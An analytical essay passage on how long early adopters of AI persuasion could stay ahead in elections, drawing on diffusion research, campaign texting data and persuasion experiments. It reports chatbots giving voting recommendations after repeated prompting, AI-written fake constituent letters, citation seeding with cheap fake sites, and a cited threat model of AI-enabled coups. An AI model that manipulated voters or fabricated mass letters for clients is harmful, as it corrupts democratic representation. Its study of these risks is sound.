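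The estimates come from curves that show how, for example, the number of telephone lines grew relative to the size of a country's economy. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but they sit further to the right where telephones arrived later and lower where people used fewer of them once they had arrived. Across all 25 technologies, the average delay in arrival was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies they had 47% as intensively as Western countries did.

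Over two centuries, poor countries came to receive new inventions nearly as soon as rich countries did, but they fell further behind in how much they used them. Comin and Mestieri conclude that the income gap grew in the twentieth century because of differences in use, and no longer because of differences in arrival.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, bring the record closer to the present. They find that the average delay in arrival fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those since 2000. Developing economies still use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones, though the gap shows signs of closing for the newest. The paper writes the curve, in simplified form, as:

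log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the date, τ is the year of invention and D is the delay before the technology arrives. The constant a includes the depth of use, and b and c set the common shape of the curve. Because D is inside a logarithm, its effect shrinks as the technology ages, while the effect of a difference in a stays the same. Three years after the invention, the gap between a country with no delay and one with a two-year delay is proportional to ln(3/1), or 1.10. After twenty years it is proportional to ln(20/18), or 0.11. In the full model, delay also sets late countries back in a second, usually smaller, way, because they go on using older versions.

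If campaigns behave in the same way, a party that got its chatbot two years late would eventually make up most of the gap, but one that got it on the first day and used it only to draft press releases would stay behind until it changed how it worked. Knowing when two parties bought their software would therefore be very little help in judging which was ahead.

The number of years found for countries can't be applied to campaigns, because a country may have to build roads before it can use lorries, while two parties in the same country already share telephone networks and can recruit from the same universities. The order in which countries adopt technologies may be a better guide. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. The gaps between them in the use of a typical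 technology closed by about 4% a year, a rate that halves a gap in 17 years. If parties also keep their order, the same party will get each new tool first and have a short lead each time.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it, so some organisations cannot adopt methods they can afford. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and change. Suicide bombing cost very little, but established armed groups such as the Provisional IRA did not take it up, while newer groups less committed to other methods did. Horowitz expects rich and established powers to benefit when the main barrier is money, but newcomers to have a chance of overtaking them when it is reorganisation.

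AI persuasion looks like the second case, since a campaign can rent a chatbot for very little money. Using it well may mean spending less on television advertising and letting software talk to voters without staff approving every sentence. People whose jobs depend on the old methods will have reasons to object. This could make a large party slower to adopt than a small one, and the richest party may not be the first.

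The nearest precedent is how American parties copied each other's use of data and the internet. *Prototype Politics* (2016), by the political communication scholar Daniel Kreiss, traces this copying, partly by following the careers of campaign technology staff. In 2004, the Republicans had the better system for targeting voters, and the Democrats rebuilt theirs after losing. Former staff of Howard Dean's failed 2004 campaign founded Blue State Digital, a firm that later worked for Barack Obama. After Obama won again in 2012, the Republicans invested heavily in catching up.

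In both cases, the party that was behind invested heavily after a defeat and needed at least one more election to make the investments work. Much of the knowledge also moved with people and firms that worked for only one side. For example, a Republican candidate in 2008 could have bought database software anywhere but could hardly have hired Obama's data team.

Rivals may catch up faster with AI, because the supplier has already built much of the skill into the product. Campaigns can also read published research to learn which instructions work. They still have to test those instructions on their own voters, since the wrong prompt can reduce a model's persuasive effect by almost half, as happened with GPT-5. A party that regularly measures opinion before and after its conversations would notice such a drop within weeks, while a party that doesn't might blame the candidate for the weak results.

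Rivals also have to know that there is something to copy. Fink and colleagues describe epidemic models, in which organisations adopt a technology after seeing others use it successfully. Everyone can see a television advertisement, including the other side's consultants, but a chatbot's conversations with individual voters are mostly private, and the results stay on the early adopter's computers. Rivals might see screenshots that voters share or hire the early adopter's staff, but they would not learn from either how many points the conversations gained.

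### Permission to use it

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the lead could last much longer. According to the report, a handful of people could gain exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts at persuasion and strategy. A later section covers how such people might seize power.

Competition between developers may weaken because training the largest models is becoming so expensive that fewer companies can afford it. Governments might also merge the remaining projects for national security, which Forethought thinks could create a lead of many years. The first developer whose AI systems can do AI research could use them to build better systems and pull away from everyone else. It could then use its lead to buy more computer chips or to lobby for restrictions on competitors.

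Access could narrow inside the leading developer as well. Companies already use new models internally for months before selling them. Forethought expects them to hold back dangerous abilities for longer and to give fewer of their own staff full access. If AI replaced the researchers, perhaps only executives or senior officials would still have access to the best system. When Forethought was writing in April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know that a gap existed.

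Faster progress would also make each month of delay more valuable. If AI research went ten times as fast as it does today, holding a model back for four months would give its developer a lead equal to 40 months of progress at today's pace. The open-weight lags of 2026 don't rule this out, because they come from a period when several developers were improving at similar speeds.

So far, the number of leading developers does not seem to have fallen. Forethought noted that by April 2025 only three companies had ever led a well-known test of scientific knowledge. A year later, four companies had models within two points of one another on Epoch AI's index. These are different measures, so the comparison is rough, and one company could still pull ahead if it automated its research first.

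It is also uncertain how much a more capable system would add to persuasion. Forethought says it is unclear how large AI's advantage over humans will be in campaigning and political strategy. It still considers the danger likely enough to recommend sharing such abilities with the public wherever possible, partly because wide sharing seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

This recommendation is hard to reconcile with the same report's forecast that developers will probably keep superhuman persuasion from the public for a long time. If sharing it is fairly safe, developers have little safety reason to withhold it. They might still withhold it out of self-interest or excessive caution, or because the same model has another capability that is dangerous.

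The last of these has already happened. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to a few customers and to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software before others have comparable tools. The partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI imposed a narrower restriction when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

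Both companies were worried about hacking, and neither restriction is evidence that they considered the model too persuasive. Anthropic withheld a whole general-purpose model, so only those with access could use whatever extra persuasive ability it had. OpenAI withheld only one kind of use, so a campaign that rents Astra can't use it to break into a network, but the restriction doesn't reduce its ability to persuade. Restrictions meant to prevent hacking could therefore give early adopters a lead in persuasion, but only if the developer withholds the entire model.

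Developers' safety policies differ in how they treat persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous abilities that the company would measure before releasing a model. The April 2025 revision removed it and left it mainly to rules about how customers may use the product. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but none for persuasion.

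A threshold like Google DeepMind's could delay a release for everyone outside the company. Usage rules are more likely to create a gap between campaigns. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers from using its models for political campaigning or lobbying. Until the company notices, a party that ignores the rule can use a tool that compliant rivals have given up. Uneven enforcement could therefore give some campaigns a lead even if every campaign has an account. The rule also leaves OpenAI free to decide how its own chatbot answers political questions.

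Open-weight models limit how long any of these restrictions can last. AISI points out that developers cannot withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, and that it is often easy to undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Governments have so far paid more attention to closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

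If open-weight models continue to follow three to seven months behind, a developer that releases a model only to chosen users gives them a lead of about that length, plus the time rivals need to learn to use the open equivalent. Rivals would wait much longer for access only if AI progress accelerated inside one developer, as Forethought fears, or if governments stopped developers from publishing their strongest models.

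### Two leads and an election calendar

A rival would be about four months behind if it had to wait for an open-weight model and could use it at once, and about 24 months behind if it also had to lose an election before taking the tool seriously. Neither figure is a forecast, but they show that when a lead begins can matter as much as how long it lasts.

The next American presidential election is on 7 November 2028. The table follows each lead from two starting dates.

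| Lead begins | 4-month lead ends | 24-month lead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | May 2027, 18 months before the vote | January 2029, after the vote |
| 1 July 2028 | 1 November 2028, six days before the vote | July 2030, four months before the midterm elections |

A campaign that gains a four-month lead in January 2027 can use it to raise money or recruit volunteers, but its rivals then have a year and a half to respond with equal tools before the November 2028 election. A four-month lead starting in July 2028 covers the party conventions and almost all of the autumn campaign. Many Americans vote by post or in person before election day, so a large share of the votes may already have been cast by the time rivals catch up.

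The 24-month lead that begins in January 2027 also covers the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidate. Few campaigns could use all of it, because a presidential campaign seldom has staff, money and a candidate two years before the vote. A party, a wealthy donor or an AI company could start sooner.

If new tools appeared at random times, a four-month lead would have a 1 in 12 chance of including a presidential election day (4 months out of 48), and a 24-month lead would have a 1 in 2 chance. Congressional elections come every two years, so a four-month lead would have a 1 in 6 chance of including one, and a 24-month lead would be certain to. A four-month lead will usually end before the next national election, although many smaller votes take place on other dates.

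But the timing is sometimes deliberate. A campaign that discovers a better method in the spring can keep it secret and start using it in July, as long as its rivals haven't found it by then. A developer can choose its release date. And in countries without fixed terms, a governing party may be able to bring the election forward. A British prime minister can ask for an early election and hold it within about two months, so a government with a four-month lead would have time to prepare, call the vote and finish the campaign before the opposition had the same tool.

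## How many people an early user can reach

A four-month lead gives an early adopter little advantage if it reaches hardly anyone in that time. In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk with the chatbot. A campaign has to find voters who will do it unpaid, usually while they are busy with something else.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. Laboratory studies measure only acceptance.

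### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

Several firms hired out chatbots to canvass American voters by text message before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. A campaign gives the firm its speeches, press releases and website, and the firm instructs the chatbot to use only that material. If a voter replies to the first text, the chatbot takes over the conversation, and the campaign can read the transcript afterwards. One vendor, Convos, also scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how strongly they seem to support the candidate.

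Most people never reply to AI-powered campaign texts. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot, or about 1.7 for every 100 texts.

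Vector's Marty Santalucia gave a higher figure in July, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond (NPR, *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). Both figures could be right if most replies are just requests to stop, or if the firm texts the same person several times.

Suppose a candidate for Congress texts 300,000 voters once each and gets 1.2 conversations per 100 texts, or 3,600 in total. If one in 25 conversations changed a vote, as in the 2024 American election experiment, and every change favoured the candidate, the campaign would gain about 140 votes, which would matter only in a very close race.

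For a campaign's staff, though, 35,000 conversations would take about 8,200 hours at 14 minutes each, the median in the 2026 British experiments. That is roughly four years of full-time work for one person. A chatbot does this cheaply, but a rich rival could hire four people or recruit volunteers. A chatbot also does little to increase the number of people who reply, since they decide whether to reply based on one text from an unknown number. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends that first text.

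Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks chatbots may still extend a campaign's reach, because some voters who would not talk to a stranger at the door will talk to a machine. Santalucia's account gives this some support. He says 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. One woman told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, something she said she had never told anyone. An hour by text can include long gaps, but few volunteers could give every such voter that much time.

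Text messages may also remove much of AI's advantage in persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Convos tells its chatbots to open with one sentence, an introduction and a question. Vector trained its own in deep canvassing, which did worse in the 2025 British tests than a plain instruction to be persuasive. The vendors may well be right that people don't answer long messages from strangers, but then the style that gets replies is not the most persuasive one.

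### Which campaigns used it

Democrats and Republicans both use AI, but people who work in campaign technology mostly think Republicans have adopted it faster. Santalucia told NPR that Democratic campaigns are more hesitant to try new technology. Wilson suggested that Democrats worry more about AI's effects on the environment and unions. Push Digital Group, a Republican company, is among the firms that have gone furthest. According to Campaigns & Elections' *The Republican Digital Firm Making a Big Bet on AI* (2025), it set out to use AI in every part of its business and began taking on candidates for minor offices because the work had become cheaper.

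It is unclear which party texted more voters with AI. The vendors told NPR that their clients prefer to keep quiet, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. The detailed numbers come from a Democratic firm and a Democratic candidate, so they could understate Republican use. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had about half that many. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage".

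Some firms chose not to use chatbots. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which organises and raises funds for progressives, thought the risk that a chatbot would give false information, or say something horrific in the candidate's voice, outweighed the benefit.

Early users can reach more people because being first attracts publicity. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes several uses of AI before the 2024 elections as publicity stunts that got attention because they were new. In 2023, the congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels became the first to make automated phone calls with an AI that could hold a conversation. Once many candidates have made such calls, journalists are unlikely to write about another one who does.

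Early adopters may also make voters less responsive to later ones. Alter says that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One Cleveland voter told NPR that she sometimes got five political texts a day and that they made her "super, super annoyed". If AI makes texting more attractive to campaigns, voters will get more texts and probably answer fewer. A rival that adopts the same chatbot two years later could then get a much lower reply rate.

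Since the vote on 3 November, no campaign or vendor appears to have published a measurement of how many votes AI texting won. To find out, a campaign would have to avoid texting a random group of voters and compare them with the rest, which it has little reason to do if it thinks its tool works.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen, Kalla and their co-authors tried to estimate the cost of both steps of persuasion. In an experiment in December 2024, Americans either watched a video or talked with a chatbot that argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Both methods raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. The researchers counted each additional supporter at that point as one persuaded voter, though someone who agrees with a policy may not vote for a candidate who backs it.

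They then estimated what it would cost to get people's attention outside a survey. For the video, they used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements, which campaign practitioners put at about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election season. Viewers of such advertisements are much less attentive than survey participants, so the researchers assumed that the video would have 1% of the effect it had in the survey, or 0.05 percentage points. At 5 cents a view, persuading one voter would cost $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

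To get people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers ran advertisements on Meta's platforms, ran them again with an offer of $1 for chatting, and priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter | Voters it might persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation | $3.68 | $74 | no estimate |
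| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 offer | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 |

Running the AI model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all of the $3.68 was spent finding someone willing to talk, so a cheaper model would hardly change the total. The $1 offer was seen by 8,253 people and led to 102 conversations, or 1.2 per 100 people. Vector's rate was almost the same, even though it offered no money.

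The figure of 57,000 voters depends on the invitation reaching 130 million adults, about half the country. Chen and colleagues warn that the figure may be too high, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other senders. Prolific is cheaper but had only about 110,000 active American users, too few for a national campaign.

The comparison's assumptions heavily favour chatbots. The 1% was the lowest guess among the 12 experts the researchers consulted, and the median was 14%. At the median, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. The researchers also assumed that a conversation would be just as effective outside the survey as inside it, although they noticed that people on Prolific engaged more than people who came through Meta. These assumptions make sense if the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger,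 but they do not establish that chatbots cost less per persuaded voter.

With newer models, Chen and colleagues later measured an immediate effect of 20.3 points for the same policy. If the effect after a month grew in proportion, it would be about 7.8 points, and the cost would fall from $48–$74 to about $31–$47. A model that is 50% more persuasive therefore saves as much money as a one-third cut in the price of attention.

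An early adopter can also save money by buying advertising early, since political ads usually get more expensive as an election approaches and more campaigns bid for the same space. But voters persuaded months before the election have more time to change their minds again.

### Whether small effects so far mean small effects later

Campaigns struggled to change votes long before chatbots. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate was that campaign contact has, on average, zero effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections.

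Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet or a visit from a stranger seldom gives them a reason to reconsider. Campaign contact did sometimes persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. It also worked when campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

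Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero doesn't necessarily apply to chatbots, which can answer every objection with a page of evidence, something few canvassers have time to do. Still, the result makes it reasonable to expect chatbots to persuade ordinary voters less than paid participants, and it gives early adopters a reason to prefer primaries, where voters can rely less on party loyalty.

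Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, argue more broadly in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that fears about generative AI in elections are overstated. Voters already have far more political content than they can read, so more or better content does not by itself win their attention. Their choices also depend on many things besides the messages they see, including party loyalty and their own circumstances.

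The midterms fit this argument quite well. Spending on AI-generated ads grew from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but Democrats won by a landslide. In Texas, James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whose campaign had released an AI-generated video of Talarico drawing on a Bible with a crayon. Foreign campaigns also had trouble finding an audience. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from accounts in their own circles.

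But nobody can tell from an election result what effect the advertisements had. Without them, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if some voters found the advertisements manipulative. Also, most of this money paid for pictures and videos, which do not use AI's ability to argue with one person at a time.

A more general reply to Simon and Altay, which the "yet" in their title partly anticipates, is that early use doesn't show how persuasive AI campaigns could become. A few dozen campaigns were learning to use a new product through a channel that many voters already disliked, and Alter herself thinks AI is better used to find new ways to reach people. If future campaigns persuade one voter in ten to talk instead of one in a hundred, their average effect will grow tenfold without any improvement in the model. Nobody has yet shown how to do that. Simon and Altay's argument is much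 stronger when a persuader has to look for an audience than when people come to the AI themselves.

### People who ask a chatbot on their own initiative

Campaigns spend heavily to get voters' attention, but a chatbot already has the attention of voters who ask it about an election. In a Pew Research Center survey from October, 8% of American adults said they used chatbots for election information (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is about 21 million people, some 600 times as many as talked with Vector's chatbots. About 40% of those 21 million, or roughly 3% of all American adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

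Other surveys give higher figures. In a September poll for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, about one in five voters said they consulted chatbots about election news and voting, with similar rates in both parties, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found in May that 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Another survey found that 40% of adults had already done so. Question wording probably explains much of the difference, since "election information" can mean a candidate's tax plan or a polling station's opening hours. Many more people see AI summaries at the top of their search results without asking for them.

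Even regular users seldom discuss elections with AI. Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude from October 2026 and found that 0.51% were about elections or voting, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. In those conversations, users mostly asked about candidates' positions.

The same article describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly and lived in one of 35 states with a Senate race. In October, the researchers let them ask ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini whatever they wanted about the election, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. That share does not apply to voters in general, many of whom rarely use a chatbot. The researchers did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

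The chatbots' answers depended on how much users had said about themselves. When users gave no views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with the other two chatbots in between.

Princeton researchers seemed to find the opposite when they had 160 people in five states with close Senate races send a fixed list of questions through their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the vote. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When the researchers repeated the test about a week after the election, ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, according to Princeton CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should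 have voted for* (2026). Most of those 34 favoured Democrats.

The most likely explanation is that the Yale participants could ask follow-up questions and talk for as long as they liked, while the Princeton participants sent set questions. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, journalists posing as New York voters tried five chatbots, and all five refused at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated politics.

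A recommendation that matches a voter's politics does not necessarily help either side. The pre-election answers in the Princeton test leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, when ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was turned on. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users may come away more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". Such an assistant may make people surer of a choice they already leaned towards, and both Republicans and Democrats use it.

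A chatbot's influence could be greater in contests where voters have no leaning to reinforce. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots mainly for minor races with little news coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California Democrat who had 61 candidates for governor to choose from, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which of them best fitted his values. The companies that run the assistants can already reach voters through such conversations, which no campaign could have bought.

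A campaign can still try to get its material into chatbots' answers. Strategists have started to publish more of it in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, which studies democracy and law, told NPR that an answer about a candidate "just may reflect who worked hardest to get into it". This favours early adopters, at least until their rivals publish as much.

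Reaching many people is also very cheap. In an experiment by Caucus AI, researchers set up fake campaign websites under candidates' names, and within 48 hours chatbots were citing one that had cost $12, according to the Mexican outlet Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* (2026). The share of ChatGPT's answers that cited anonymous, AI-written voting guides rose from 7% in the period up to August to 18% in September, close to Wikipedia's 21%.

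A campaign gains much less from a chatbot's citation than from a conversation, because the chatbot may quote the campaign's opponent in the next sentence. The chatbot's supplier can also end the advantage without warning. Before the election, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice. About a week after the vote, Princeton CITP found no citations of it in such answers. A similar change could waste the months a campaign had spent learning which sources ChatGPT tends to cite.

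### Reaching officials

An early adopter who wants to influence a law needs to reach far fewer people. In a field experiment in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States. Each email appeared to come from a constituent with a view on an issue such as gun control or abortion. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the others. Kreps and Kriner described the results in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023).

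The legislators' offices were less likely to answer the AI-written emails, but by under two percentage points. A reply shows that somebody in the office thought the letter deserved an answer, but Kreps and Kriner did not test whether any legislators changed their minds. Still, two researchers with a 2020 model got the attention of hundreds of offices, while a texting firm needs to send tens of thousands of messages to hold a few hundred conversations.

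Letters influence legislators partly because they take effort to write. If 500 people in a district each spend half an hour on one, many more probably care about the subject. A chatbot can write 500 different letters in minutes, so an early adopter can make a small group look like a large one while legislators' offices still assume that each letter took effort. Once the offices learn what AI can do, they will trust all letters less, even genuine ones. The method would then no longer work for the early adopter or for rivals who catch up.

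Public comments on proposed regulations have the same weakness. An agency that receives thousands of similar objections may conclude that a rule is unpopular. It can guard against fake comments fairly easily, for instance by calling a random sample of the people whose names appear on the comments and asking whether they sent them. But this takes staff and time, and an agency that suspects nothing is unlikely to do it before it votes.

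AI does little to help people get private meetings with policymakers. A committee of 15 legislators, each with two trusted aides, comes to 45 people, and an established lobbying firm can already meet them all. A chatbot can help the firm prepare a better argument for each meeting, but it will not get a newcomer a meeting. In private lobbying, the early adopters with the most to gain are therefore those who already know the people they want to persuade.

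## How long changed opinions last

A campaign that persuades voters in March gains nothing in November if they have returned to their old views by then. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that most experiments test whether a chatbot can persuade someone in a single encounter, and that few check later whether the change lasted.

### Five to ten months after one conversation

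The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters, canvassers and ordinary people. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants to answer the same questions again. In the three experiments on British policy, about seven in ten participants (2,782 people) did so, five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten.

The table shows the effect on agreement among these 2,782 people, in percentage points over the control group, with 95% confidence intervals for the later figures.

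| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) |

About 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect, but the intervals are too wide to show that AI's effect fades more slowly. There is clearer evidence that AI's remaining effect was still larger. An early adopter whose rival relied on people would have kept roughly a quarter of its advantage in persuasion, and only among voters who had taken part in the conversation.

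In their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect faded faster than the human one. They had some reason to expect that it would, because opinions that people change without much thought tend not to last, and AI's long, rapid messages may have left listeners little time to think. The researchers also argue that an effect still measurable months later can't just come from participants telling them what they wanted to hear. That seems right about the 1.9 points that remained, but politeness could still explain some of the 11 points that disappeared.

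The researchers did not publish a plan for the follow-up before collecting the data. Publishing such a plan, called preregistration, stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one. That risk is fairly small here, because they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments. People who came back may also differ from those who didn't, though return rates were similar for AI and human conversations, and AI's lead remained after the researchers corrected for dropouts.

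In a follow-up to the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after the conversation and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second donation, although AI had originally raised giving by 21.3 percentage points. The interval for the difference between AI and the canvassers runs from −2.2 to 5.0 points, so AI may still have had a small advantage. The charity kept the money from the first round, and a campaign that wants a donation or a signature may not mind much if the effect fades within months.

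### Shorter follow-ups

Earlier studies had shorter follow-ups. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in one set of conversations and 42% in another. David Rand gave a higher figure of about half in the AFP article in Vanguard. Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month.

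A third of that effect would leave even the voters who moved most little more than a point from where they started. Press accounts disagree about which voters those were. AFP reported that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that Harris supporters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump supporters only 2.3 points towards Harris.

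Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a video of a human advocate. When 3,412 people answered again five weeks later, the researchers found no distinguishable difference between the remaining effects of the two. This is evidence against the idea that a conversation with AI has a more lasting effect on opinions than other forms of persuasion do.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the most durable result. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale relative to a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. When the researchers contacted participants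 again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant change in belief since the conversation.

| Subject of the conversation | Time since | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| American presidential candidates (Vargiu and Nai) | 1 month | about a third |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | no measurable loss |
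| British policies (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In an older test by OpenAI, almost none of the persuasive effect remained after a week. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's safety report on that model, describes an experiment in which more than 3,800 Americans heard AI audio clips or held spoken conversations with the model about which party they preferred. A week later, the effect of the conversations was 0.8% and that of the clips was slightly negative. The AI conversations had initially been only 65% as effective as conversations with a human, so there was a smaller effect to lose. Party preference is probably harder to shift for long than an opinion on a policy that people seldom think about.

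### Why the conspiracy beliefs stayed changed

The two-month result has held up reasonably well. The change between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect was still 12.7 points. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues issued corrected data that reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later.

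One explanation is that the chatbot removed people's reasons for their belief. Someone who believes in a plot because of a photograph has less reason to believe in it after learning where the photograph came from, and will usually still remember that two months later. By contrast, an argument about the minimum wage adds a few considerations on one side of a question that has many on both, and the listener may forget them or hear others.

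The participants' surroundings may also have affected how long the change lasted. Someone who gives up a theory about a moon landing may not hear it mentioned again for months, whereas news and conversation constantly remind people of their party's position on immigration. But belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which Republican politicians have often repeated, also fell by 10.6 points immediately after the treatment.

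A third possibility is that the effect lasted because the chatbot was mostly accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Costello and others in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. If those false beliefs lasted just as long, accuracy would not be the explanation, and anyone with a good chatbot could create lasting belief in specific claims. If they faded, lasting persuasion would favour the side whose claims were accurate, and having the chatbot first would matter less.

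For a campaign, the practical difference is between asking voters to support a candidate and asking them to drop a particular belief about one. A voter who learns that a candidate never cast a vote an opponent accused her of casting may well remember the correction in November. But campaigns need to correct specific beliefs like this less often than they need to win support for a candidate.

### Advertisements and doorstep conversations

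Chatbots' effects on opinions do not look unusually short-lived compared with those of television advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment from early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas. The incumbent's campaign let the researchers randomize when advertising started in each media market and how much ran, with a budget of about $2 million. They interviewed roughly 1,000 registered voters by telephone every day. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect largely disappeared within a week or two.

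*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) studied the 2000 presidential election and several state and congressional races in 2006. It too found that most of the effect of advertising decayed quickly, though some of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race. In the smaller races, advertising had a larger immediate effect, but that effect decayed faster and more completely. If AI follows the same pattern, its effects may also fade fastest in the obscure contests where it moves opinion most.

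They suggest that people use advertisements in two ways. A viewer may remember a claim for a few days and draw on it if a pollster calls. Or the viewer may immediately revise their overall impression of the candidate, and that impression can last after they have forgotten the claim.

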